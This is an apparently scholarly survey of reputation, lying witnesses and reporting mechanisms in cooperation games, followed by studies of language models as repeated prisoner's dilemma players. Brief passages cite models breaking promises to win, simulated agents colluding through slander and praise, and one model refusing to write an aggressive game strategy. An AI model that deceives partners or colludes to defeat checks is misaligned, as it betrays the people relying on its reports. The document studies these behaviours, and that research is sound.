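A standing rule also creates a new reason to lie. Ben could refuse Dan out of selfishness and claim that Dan had refused Ann. If others believe him, Ben saves a point and keeps his standing, while Dan loses his. If Cara believes Ben and refuses Dan, she can lose her standing too, because anyone who knows Dan's true record will think she had no good reason to refuse him.

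### Slander among delivery agents

In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) tested how much damage such lies do by simulating 100 agents that each had to deliver 500 packages from a central depot. Four straight routes lead out of the depot to destinations at distances of 1 to 3, and a delivery costs an agent twice the distance. An agent can also carry another agent's package. If its own package is going to distance 3 and the other to distance 2 on the same route, the favour costs the helper 2 units and saves the other agent 4.

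Sen's reciprocators agree to a request with probability

1/(1 + eˣ), where x = (C − βA − B)/τ.

C is the extra cost of the favour, and A is the helper's average cost per task. B is the helper's balance with the agent asking, which is the cost that agent has saved the helper minus the cost of the help it has received from the helper. The constant β sets how generous the helper is to strangers, and τ sets how gradually its willingness falls as the cost rises.

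An agent working alone needs about 2,000 units of time for its 500 packages, so A is about 4. With β at 0.5 and τ at 0.75, a reciprocator agrees to help a stranger in half of cases when the favour takes 2 units of time, and in about 2 percent of cases when it takes 5. With β at 2, it almost always helps a stranger, because no favour takes more than 5 units and the chance of agreeing falls to one half only when a favour would take 8.

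Selfish agents ask for help but never give it. At a β of 0.5, reciprocators finished faster than selfish agents unless the selfish made up about 80 percent of the group or more. At a β of 2, selfish agents did better than reciprocators in every mixture. But when only 10 percent of agents were selfish, the reciprocators also did better at a β of 2 than at 0.5, because they helped each other more. Their caution at the lower β limited exploitation but also kept them from forming useful partnerships.

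Sharing opinions seemed to solve this problem. Before deciding whether to help, a "believing" reciprocator asks every agent except the requester for its balance with the requester, and uses the total in place of B. Selfish agents then gained much less, even when they were numerous, because a reciprocator could refuse them without first being exploited itself.

This worked only while the selfish agents reported truthfully. Sen then had them lie about any agent that had helped them. They reversed the sign of the balance, so a selfish agent that had gained 6 units from a helper reported −6, and the most helpful agents received the worst reports. A few liars made no noticeable difference, but when they made up more than about half of the group, the reciprocators stopped helping each other and did all their own work.

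Liars that worked together did far more damage. They slandered helpers in the same way and reported a balance of 10 with every other selfish agent. Once the liars made up more than 20 percent of the group, they overwhelmed the believing reciprocators. The reciprocators ended up doing about 75 percent more work than if they had never helped anyone. When liars made up about 60 percent of the group, they cut their own work by about half.

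A rough calculation from Sen's formula shows why praise was so effective. If 60 of the 100 agents are in the ring, a member asking for help has 59 others to vouch for it, which adds 590 to its total. The reciprocators then spend about 600 units on it between them before they begin to refuse, instead of fewer than ten. Each unit they spend saves the liar a little over one and a half units of work, so it avoids roughly 1,000 of its 2,000 units, which fits Sen's result.

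Sen's remedy was for reciprocators to count only reports from agents with which they have a positive balance. Selfish agents never help, so their reports are never counted. Slandering others or praising each other therefore has no effect, and Sen obtained identical results for colluding liars and ordinary selfish agents.

When half the group were colluding liars and β was 2, the reciprocators needed 1,630 units on average, about 18 percent fewer than if they had worked alone. The liars needed 1,944, about 3 percent fewer than working alone. Sen then varied one setting at a time.

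| Setting | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packages per agent | 10 to 500 | Reciprocators ahead above about 100 |
| Number of agents | 50 to 500 | Liars ahead at 500 |
| Generosity to strangers (β) | 0.5 to 30 | Liars ahead above 15 |
| Gradualness (τ) | 0.04 to 4 | Reciprocators ahead throughout |

Liars can exploit reciprocators until the reciprocators learn whom to trust. The trust rule shortened this period considerably, since reciprocators without shared opinions needed about 500 packages each to overtake selfish agents in similar conditions. In a group of 500, each reciprocator lost a little to each of many liars, and 500 packages were too few to make up the loss.

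The remedy's main weakness is its assumption that helpful agents are honest. Sen acknowledges that a helpful agent might slander a good partner to keep that partner's help for itself, and suggests that agents learn separately who is helpful and who is truthful.

A ring could also assign some of its members to win trust. If such a member gives up 1 unit to save a reciprocator 2, the reciprocator will trust its reports, and the member's praise for a colleague is then worth 10 units. The rule counts every trusted report in full, however small the favour that earned the trust. Sen did not test such a ring, but the Southampton team won its tournaments with a similar division of labour.

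His percentages do not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, because in his setting only one agent decides at a time and some favours take five times as much work as others. Sen argues that tit for tat would do badly there, because an exploiter could return a small favour and then ask for a large one. Refusal also does less harm than defection, because a refused agent is left with only the work it already had, whereas a player who cooperates with a defector scores less than if both had defected.

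### What people report about each other

Sen's agents answer every question about their partners and lose nothing by answering. Nesterov (2023), in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, examined what people do when they have to volunteer the information. His participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups, with new random pairs every round and payoffs of 30, 25, 10 and 5 points.

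In the first experiment, which he ran with his supervisor Kenju Kamei in 2018, 360 students at the University of York played in groups of eight, with a 95 percent chance of another round. After each round, most of them could report their partner's move, and the software allowed only true reports. A report was either free or cost 1 point, while mutual cooperation earned each player 15 points more than mutual defection. The report was either shown only to the partner's next partner or kept on a record for all later partners.

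| Cost of a report | Who saw it | Moves reported | Cooperation compared with no reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | next partner | 71.7% | higher |
| Nothing | all later partners | 77.5% | higher |
| 1 point | next partner | 20.7% | no clear difference |
| 1 point | all later partners | 28.4% | higher |

Without reports, participants cooperated 35 percent of the time. Free reports raised this to 50 percent when only the next partner saw them and to 58 percent when they stayed on record. Even a tiny charge for reporting stopped most people from doing it, but a lasting record partly made up for this because the few reports accumulated. Participants in that condition took several games to learn to use the record.

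Players who paid to report a partner were often cooperators who had just met a defector. When players had to pay to report and reports stayed on record, cooperators reported 56 percent of the defectors they met and 39 percent of the other cooperators. Defectors reported fewer than 20 percent of their partners.

The second experiment, at Durham University in 2020 and 2021, allowed false reports. Its 150 participants played in groups of six, with a 90 percent chance of another round. One condition had no reports. In another, participants could pay to give their partner one to five stars, and in the third they could also add a written review. Cooperation averaged 31 percent without reports, 52 percent with stars and 69 percent with stars and reviews. Participants rated about a third of their partners' moves in both rating conditions, so the extra cooperation with reviews did not come from more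 frequent reporting.

Of the 1,322 reviews, 948 mentioned the partner's move, and every one that accused a partner of defecting was accurate. This is good evidence of honesty when lying brings no benefit. Making a false accusation used up points and earned the accuser none, whereas Sen's liars received help in exchange for praise. Nesterov cites a similar result by Fonseca and Peters, whose participants in a trust game mostly passed on the truth about others, although they could have lied and had no material incentive to be honest.

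The York experiment is the closest comparison in which all reports were true, but it differed from this one in group size and the chance of another round. Comparing their results therefore cannot show how much the possibility of lying reduced cooperation.

Cox and colleagues also studied true histories, with 264 participants at Ohio State University. Each game lasted ten rounds, with one player moving first and the other responding. After five games, some first movers could see how their new partners had played in the earlier ones. The partners had not known that anyone would see this, so they had no reason to change their play to impress later partners. First movers who saw their partners' histories cooperated 61 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who did not, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

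In that experiment, good histories increased trust but bad ones did not reduce it. Slander would do little harm where people discounted bad records like this, but it could do more in Durham, where each additional star in a player's average rating raised the chance that the next partner would cooperate by nine or ten percentage points. The results may differ because of how players were matched. A first mover who has ten rounds with the same partner can take a chance on a doubtful one and stop after one defection, while Nesterov's participants changed partners every round and had less to gain from such a test.

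### When a witness has reason to tell the truth

A report helps people who later meet the player it describes, so a selfish witness may not bother to make one. Nesterov also simulated the York game with a charge for reports that only the next partner saw. In almost every mixture of strategies where cooperation was worthwhile, players who never reported and relied on their own experience earned more than players who made reports and acted on those of others.

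Economists have also studied how to make witnesses honest. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, use the example of firms that agree to keep prices high. A firm cannot see a rival's secret price cut, but a fall in its own sales may suggest one. Kandori and Matsushima constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily tell each other what they have observed. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, also let players send public messages about what they had seen, and studied which incentives would make those messages truthful.

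A basic method in this field is to set the rewards so that a player's payoff does not depend on its own report. Suppose that Ann and Ben play one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, and Ben cooperates. He then reports Ann's move to Cara, who did not see the round. If he says that Ann defected, she pays a fine of 3 points. Ben's payoff depends on his report only if he receives the fine.

| Who receives the fine | What Ben reports | Ann's score if she cooperates | Ann's score if she defects |
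|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | always that she defected | 3 − 3 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Cara | the truth, since lying gains him nothing | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

If Ben receives the fine, he accuses Ann whatever she does, so she may as well defect. If Cara receives it, Ben earns the same whatever he says. If he then tells the truth, Ann does better by cooperating.

But Ben also gains nothing from honesty, so a small incentive can change what he does. If he loses a point by reporting, he stays silent. Ann can defect and give him 1 point to keep quiet, which leaves her with 4 points instead of the 3 she would earn by cooperating. Cara can give him 1 point of the 3-point fine for accusing an innocent Ann, and she keeps the other 2. Destroying the fine instead of giving it to Cara would remove her motive to bribe Ben but not Ann's, and would waste points whenever Ben made an honest mistake.

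In a repeated game without fines, other players can punish Ann by defecting against her later. A third player makes this easier, because Cara can punish Ann without changing what Ben earns. Compte proved that three or more players who are patient enough can sustain outcomes that they all prefer to a one-round equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

He also found that players can lose fewer points to deterring defection if they delay their reports. An example, not taken from his paper, illustrates this. Suppose that Ben misperceives one move in ten, and that any penalty takes the form of lost cooperation, so no one gains the points that the penalized player loses. If Ann defects, the chance that Ben reports a defection rises from 10 to 90 percent. A penalty after every such report must therefore be 2.5 points to cancel the 2 points she gains by defecting. If she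 always cooperates, she loses 2.5 points over ten rounds because of Ben's mistakes.

Suppose that Ben says nothing for ten rounds, and Ann is penalised only if he recorded at least five defections. The penalty then has to rise to about 336 points to deter even one defection, but an honest Ann incurs it so rarely that she loses only about 0.55 points per ten rounds on average. Ben has to keep his tally secret until then, or Ann could defect safely in the last few rounds whenever it was low. Ann must also have at least 336 points of future cooperation to lose, so a ten-round delay suits only long relationships.

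### Checking witnesses against each other

If two players see the same event, comparing their reports can give each a positive reason to be honest. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) uses these comparisons to build equilibria in which players report truthfully, even though sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can verify the messages directly. The comparisons are useful because the players' observations are correlated, and Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, extended Compte's technique to such observations.

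Suppose Ben and Cara both watch Ann, each independently misperceives one move in ten, and both lose 5 points if their reports differ. If Cara is honest, Ben's report differs from hers 18 percent of the time when he is honest and 82 percent when he lies. Lying loses him an extra 3.2 points on average, so he tells the truth unless he gains more than that from a lie. Honest witnesses still lose 0.9 points each on average because of their mistakes.

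Cross-checking fails if the witnesses collude. If Ben and Cara agree to accuse Ann every time, their reports never differ and they save the 0.9 points, so they gain by colluding even if they have nothing against her. A ring like Sen's would pass the same test, since its members all vouch for one another. More witnesses help as long as most of them are honest. If most of them lie, a check that penalises whoever disagrees with the majority will penalise the honest witnesses.

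Liars may not need an explicit agreement to support each other's reputations. *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021) simulates agents that talk in pairs about the honesty of one of the two or of a third agent. Each agent has its own fixed probability of telling the truth, and wants others to think it honest. Agents count those who speak well of them as friends and those who speak badly of them as enemies. When they lie, they praise their friends and disparage their enemies, so two agents that speak well of each other can end up lying in each other's favor.

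Their lies are also hard to detect. A listener is suspicious of statements that differ greatly from its own opinion, so a liar guesses what the listener believes and says something only slightly different. Most agents have a 10 percent chance of "blushing" when they lie, which gives them away. Several manipulative or destructive strategies nevertheless raised an agent's reputation considerably at the expense of others. Cliques formed, and group opinions sometimes stopped changing. *Simulating Reputation Dynamics and Their Manipulation* (2023), a later account of the same framework, attributes part of the agents' vulnerability to deception to their limited memory. They have to compress what they hear, and the resulting errors in their reasoning make them easier to deceive.

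Sen's reciprocators can judge a speaker by the help it has given them, but these agents can rely only on statements, their own opinions and an occasional blush. They also seek reputation for its own sake and never play a game in which cooperation earns points. The simulation therefore shows how slander can improve a liar's reputation, but it does not measure how much cooperation a group would lose as a result.

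## Language models as tournament players

A language model can enter a tournament without anyone designing a strategy for it, because it can read the rules in ordinary language. Some researchers have tested this by describing the game and the moves so far, then asking the model for its next move each round. Others have asked the model to write a strategy before the match, and a program then plays that strategy.

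A model that chooses each move can respond to anything in its prompt, including a message from its partner, as a deployed agent would. But the same model may play differently in the next match, so one match is weak evidence of how it usually plays. A strategy that the model writes in advance follows a fixed rule, and its owner can read and test it before using it. It shows how the model plans, but not how the model would react during play. Neither design includes much of what a deployed agent faces, such as a user's instructions, real losses and choices that are hard to classify as cooperation or defection.

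### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write strategies instead of choosing each move, partly because earlier models had chosen individual moves poorly and missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. The team asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Each model wrote 25 of each kind under each of three prompts. The first prompt described the game directly, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as something else, such as a trade negotiation. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in some tournaments each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping.

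The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened by cooperating and then played much like tit for tat. The table gives average points per round under the direct prompt, without noise.

| Strategy | Against aggressive strategies | Against cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| ChatGPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 |
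| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 |

Noise hurt Claude's strategies most. Its cooperative strategies earned 2.07 points a round from each other, while ChatGPT-4o's earned 2.62. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 in a long noisy match, so Claude's strategies evidently had no effective way to recover from accidents.

Willis and colleagues then ran Moran processes with twelve players, 100 times for each setting. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The table shows how often aggressive players took over when the models wrote strategies under the direct prompt. The first row shows what would happen if all attitudes scored equally.

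| Model and year | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference in scores | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o (2024) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
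| GPT-5.4 Mini (2026) | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Selection worked against aggression in nearly every setting. Whether cooperative or neutral players took over matters much less, because their strategies behaved almost identically.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive players by making it harder to tell deliberate defections from accidents. A simpler explanation, which also fits most of the table, is that noise lowers cooperators' scores and narrows the gap between them and aggressive players, so chance decides more of the runs. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, noise moved the result towards the figure in the first row.

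The prompt could matter more than the model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive players took over in 59 percent of the noiseless runs that they began with a two-thirds majority, up from 12 percent. But the rewritten strategies were less aggressive. They earned 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 before, so a population of them would be much better off than the label "aggressive" suggests.

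Zúñiga Bolívar calls the protocol identical to the original, but ChatGPT-4o turned every strategy into code in the earlier study, whereas each company's model coded its own in the later one. Some of the apparent change between generations could therefore come from the programming. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse. That study used a different selection process, so it is unclear how far the results conflict.

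### Models that choose every move

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models in ten-round matches, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 in the main version of the game. They expressed each model's score as a percentage of the most it could have earned if every choice by both players had favoured it. Across several prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4 (2023) scored 87 percent, Claude 2 (2023) and text-davinci-003 (2022) each scored 84 percent, text-davinci-002 (2022) 81 percent, and Llama 2 70B (2023) 73 percent.

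GPT-4 started by cooperating but stopped for good after its partner defected once. The clearest case was a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's play unforgiving, although they acknowledge that defecting can be the best choice in a match of known length. It was the best choice against this partner, which never retaliated. From the second round onwards, GPT-4 could earn 90 points by defecting and only 72 by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would play, it defected in all ten rounds. The test therefore does not show whether GPT-4 was retaliating for the first round or exploiting a harmless partner.

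Uncertain endings better test whether a model's choices take future rounds into account. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models played against classic strategies such as tit for tat. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after every round, with a limit of 30 rounds, which implies average lengths of about 9.6, 4 and 1.3 rounds. Six of the tournaments began with two copies of each of twelve players, and strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases. The table shows results for two models, GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025).

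| Chance of ending | Gemini's cooperation | GPT-4o mini's cooperation | Gemini's final copies | GPT-4o mini's final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Tit for tat deters constant defection only if the chance of another round is at least one half, which is true in the first two settings but not the third. In the third, Gemini cooperated less, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more and died out. Their average scores in that setting, 2.21 points a move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, are not directly comparable because they cover different phases. GPT-4o mini's average comes only from the early phases, when there were still cooperators, while Gemini's also includes the later phases, when almost everyone defected.

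The populations in the second setting did not change at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign of an unusually stable balance, but rounding could also explain it. With two copies of each player, a strategy had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a copy, or 13 percent below average to lose one, so smaller differences had no effect.

The last tournament began with four copies of each of five types of player. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a program that estimated its opponent's strategy finished with six copies each, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) with five and GPT-4o mini with three, while a random player died out. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63 percent of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be luck. Luck is a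 much less likely explanation for GPT-4o mini's collapse in the shortest matches.

### The 2026 results

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models were told that each prisoner's dilemma match would last ten rounds. The table shows cooperation rates for three of the models in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

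| Model and year | All rounds | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (2025) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

The first column is the least reliable for comparing models, because they did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. A reciprocating model cooperates more when its partners do, so part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models could come from their different opponents. The choice of opponents does not explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it defected even against partners that had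 just cooperated.

The evidence is weak for Affonso's distinction between Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders. Tit for tat also never cooperates right after its partner defects, so a near-zero rate of cooperation after defections does not show that a model holds grudges. A grudge-holder would keep defecting after its partner resumed cooperating, and these averages do not isolate that situation.

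The last-round results are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its matches up to the ninth round and in none of them in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always at the start and only 57 percent of the time in the last round, but the approaching end of the match may not be the reason. Given how it usually responded to a partner's previous move, it would cooperate that often if about 60 percent of its partners had cooperated in the ninth round.

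A company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will play. In Affonso's study, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 50 percent of its moves and GPT-5 Mini (2025) in 6 percent. GPT-5.4 (2026) cooperated in 48 percent, although it faced only fixed strategies. A user who upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects about twice as often. Affonso mistakenly warns of a 33-fold increase, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation fell between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

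Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models more cooperative than Google's, and Zúñiga Bolívar reports the same pattern among newer models that write strategies. Affonso found the opposite with small GPT-5 models. The results may differ because of the models, the opponents, or whether the models wrote strategies or played the game themselves. No single study varied all three.

### Telling a player whom it faces

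The prompts in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included the history with the current opponent but not what kind of player it was. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament because it inferred that its opponents were not simple programs. But Gemini may just have met more cooperation, since it cooperated after 99 percent of mutually cooperative rounds both in that tournament and in the ordinary tournament with the same chance of ending.

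*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* told models in one condition that they would keep the same partner for 100 rounds. In the other condition, the prompt said that partners would change and left out the history with each partner, so the conditions differed in both what the model was told and what it could remember. The study's prompt also told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so it tested how well they imitate people.

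None of these tournaments changed only whether a model was told that it faced a copy, another model or a person, so their results can't isolate the effect of that statement. In theory, telling a model that it faces a copy could affect its choice even in a single round. If two copies receive the same prompt and neither chooses at random, they must make the same move, so each would score 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

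That argument depends on the copies being very predictable. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, ran Mixtral 8x7B (2023) with little randomness against partners that defected at random with a fixed probability. Even when the partner never defected, the model sometimes defected in more than 60 percent of rounds and sometimes hardly at all. A model also cannot check what its prompt says about its partner, so a false description could deceive it just as false source code deceives FairBot.

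In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 (2025) or another participant. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven matches.

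People's strategies differed more between the two groups. About 40 percent of those facing a person played tit for tat, but none of those facing GPT-5.2 did. About 40 percent of those facing the model cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those facing a person. But the model rarely defected first, so people playing it had few chances to show whether they would retaliate. Human partners also defected more, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the partner's identity from the effect of its behaviour.

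Earlier research reviewed by Anwar and Georgalos found that people tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, especially in single rounds without communication. The new experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, so it cannot show whether the same difference would have appeared.

In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, 195 people played GPT-4 without knowing whether their partner was human. The researchers asked one version of GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. People more often thought that version was human, and they and the model both cooperated slightly more often, but the people's scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not improve.

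### Promises before the moves

In a single round, a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so defecting still dominates. A player that intends to defect has every reason to make the same promise, so a rational partner learns nothing from it.

Repeated play is different because it can have more than one stable outcome. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each match had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. Two tit-for-tat players would expect 150 points each, and two constant defectors 85. If one of each met, the defector would expect 105 and the tit-for-tat player 68. A player choosing between these strategies does better with tit for tat if it thinks its partner is at least 27 percent likely to choose the same. (This threshold is calculated from the payoffs and is not a result from the paper.) A promise cannot force anyone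 to cooperate, but it can raise that estimate above 27 percent, and then keeping the promise is also in the player's interest.

In the experiment, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent when they could chat once before each match, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round. Similar experiments between people had found that repeated chat increased cooperation further. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that it added little here because GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten matches, followed the rules it announced and seldom defected first, so further messages had few breakdowns in cooperation to repair.

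People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats only about half the time. With these payoffs, that would still be just enough to deter constant defection. If a player retaliated after half of its partner's defections and otherwise cooperated, a constant defector would expect 145 points, compared with 150 from steady cooperation.

The experiment shows little about how people adjust to broken promises, because the model broke so few. Earlier work cited by Anwar and Georgalos found that AI-written promises were more frequent than human ones but less believed, with similar trust overall. Communication also increased cooperation with language models in single rounds, where in theory it should have no effect, evidently because some people feel bound by what they have said.

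Models do break promises in other settings, as the agents in *When Agents Lie* did, but how often depends on what the experiment rewards. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes a version in which models exchange free-form messages before each of ten moves, and the player with the higher total wins. Two players who keep every promise tie at 30 points. If one defects in the last round, it wins by 32 to 27. A broken promise can therefore decide the match, so even if models often broke promises in this version, they might not do so when only their own points counted.

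### Have the models simply read about tit for tat?

Language models were almost certainly trained on text about Axelrod's tournaments, and could be repeating it. Researchers often disguise the game by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters or colours, and Affonso also randomised the letters and their order. This removes the most obvious cue but not the structure of the game. When Willis and colleagues described a trade negotiation without game theory terms, both models still appeared to recognise the situation and applied familiar strategies.

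Payne and Alloui-Cros instead made it harder for models to rely on remembered strategies. They varied the chance that a match would end, kept reintroducing a random player in one tournament, and let models meet other models. They argue that models could not have recalled the right strategy for such conditions. Models could not have recalled the whole answer, but they could have learned from the same literature that cooperation works better when the future is long and defection when it is short. Gemini's change of behaviour therefore shows that it did more than copy tit for tat everywhere, but not that it worked out the reason for itself.

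*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used another control, in which the opponent switched strategies during the match. A model repeating a fixed sequence of moves would fail this test, but one that had memorised tit for tat would pass, since tit for tat responds to any change one round later.

This objection weakens claims about how models reason more than predictions of what they will do. An agent that cooperates because it has read about tit for tat still cooperates, provided it recognises the same kind of situation outside a game.

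### Does the wording decide the result?

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4's unforgiving play was robust to small changes in wording. They changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and stated explicit goals. Mutual cooperation with the partner that defected once stayed at or below 10 percent in all but two versions, both of which used coins.

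The 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 resumed cooperating from the third round when it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. This is a sensible reaction and not a fault in the method, because a player has more reason to forgive a defection that may have been accidental.

Social context can change how a language model plays even when the payoffs stay the same. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes GPT-4 cooperating in a single round framed as sharing between friends. Its reasoning was that a single occasion left no chance to repair the friendship, whereas in game theory the absence of later rounds is a reason to defect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic scientists sharing their findings, so Willis and colleagues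 moved the scenario to commercial engineering.

A better control for this kind of objection is to run the same game with several realistic descriptions and report the range of results. Randomising the labels does not answer it. Affonso planned to vary the descriptions but did not do so on a large scale, so the study's cooperation rates describe play in a bare, abstract game. A purchasing agent dealing with an apparent friend or rival might behave quite differently.

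### Are the points what the model is trying to earn?

A model prompted to maximise its score may have been trained to favour something else, such as being fair or agreeable. Its cooperation can then look like good strategy when the model would have cooperated anyway. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2 (2023) cooperated consistently once its opponent's chance of defecting fell below 30 percent, even though constant defection earns the most against an opponent that moves at random.

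Researchers can test for this by changing the incentives and checking whether the model's play changes. GPT-4 failed that test in Akata and colleagues' experiments because it didn't adjust to different chances of another round or to the last round of a match. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but GPT-4o mini failed in the shortest matches. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75 percent chance of the match ending and then recommended cooperating to build trust.

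A known last round is an even simpler test, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro defected there every time, as a player maximizing its points would. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction. Defecting in the last round doesn't require a long chain of reasoning, only recognizing that no rounds follow. Claude could still have missed this, or kept reciprocating out of habit.

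Asking models for their reasons helps only a little in explaining their choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and found that Gemini mentioned the length of the match more often than OpenAI's models did. They conclude that this reasoning guided the choices, but they found only a correlation. A model might mention the approaching end only in situations where it was already likely to defect.

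In Gemma-2B (2024), Chojnacki located an internal pattern associated with the word "sacrifice" and strengthened or weakened it while the model chose its fourth move. Averaged over all 64 possible histories of the first three rounds, the chance of defection was 22 percent with the pattern strengthened and 69 percent with it weakened. The payoffs in the prompt never changed, so something else was strongly influencing the choice. That influence need not be a goal, because patterns associated with "green" and "blue", the names of the two moves, also had large effects. This suggests that in a small model the choice may partly reflect a preference for a word.
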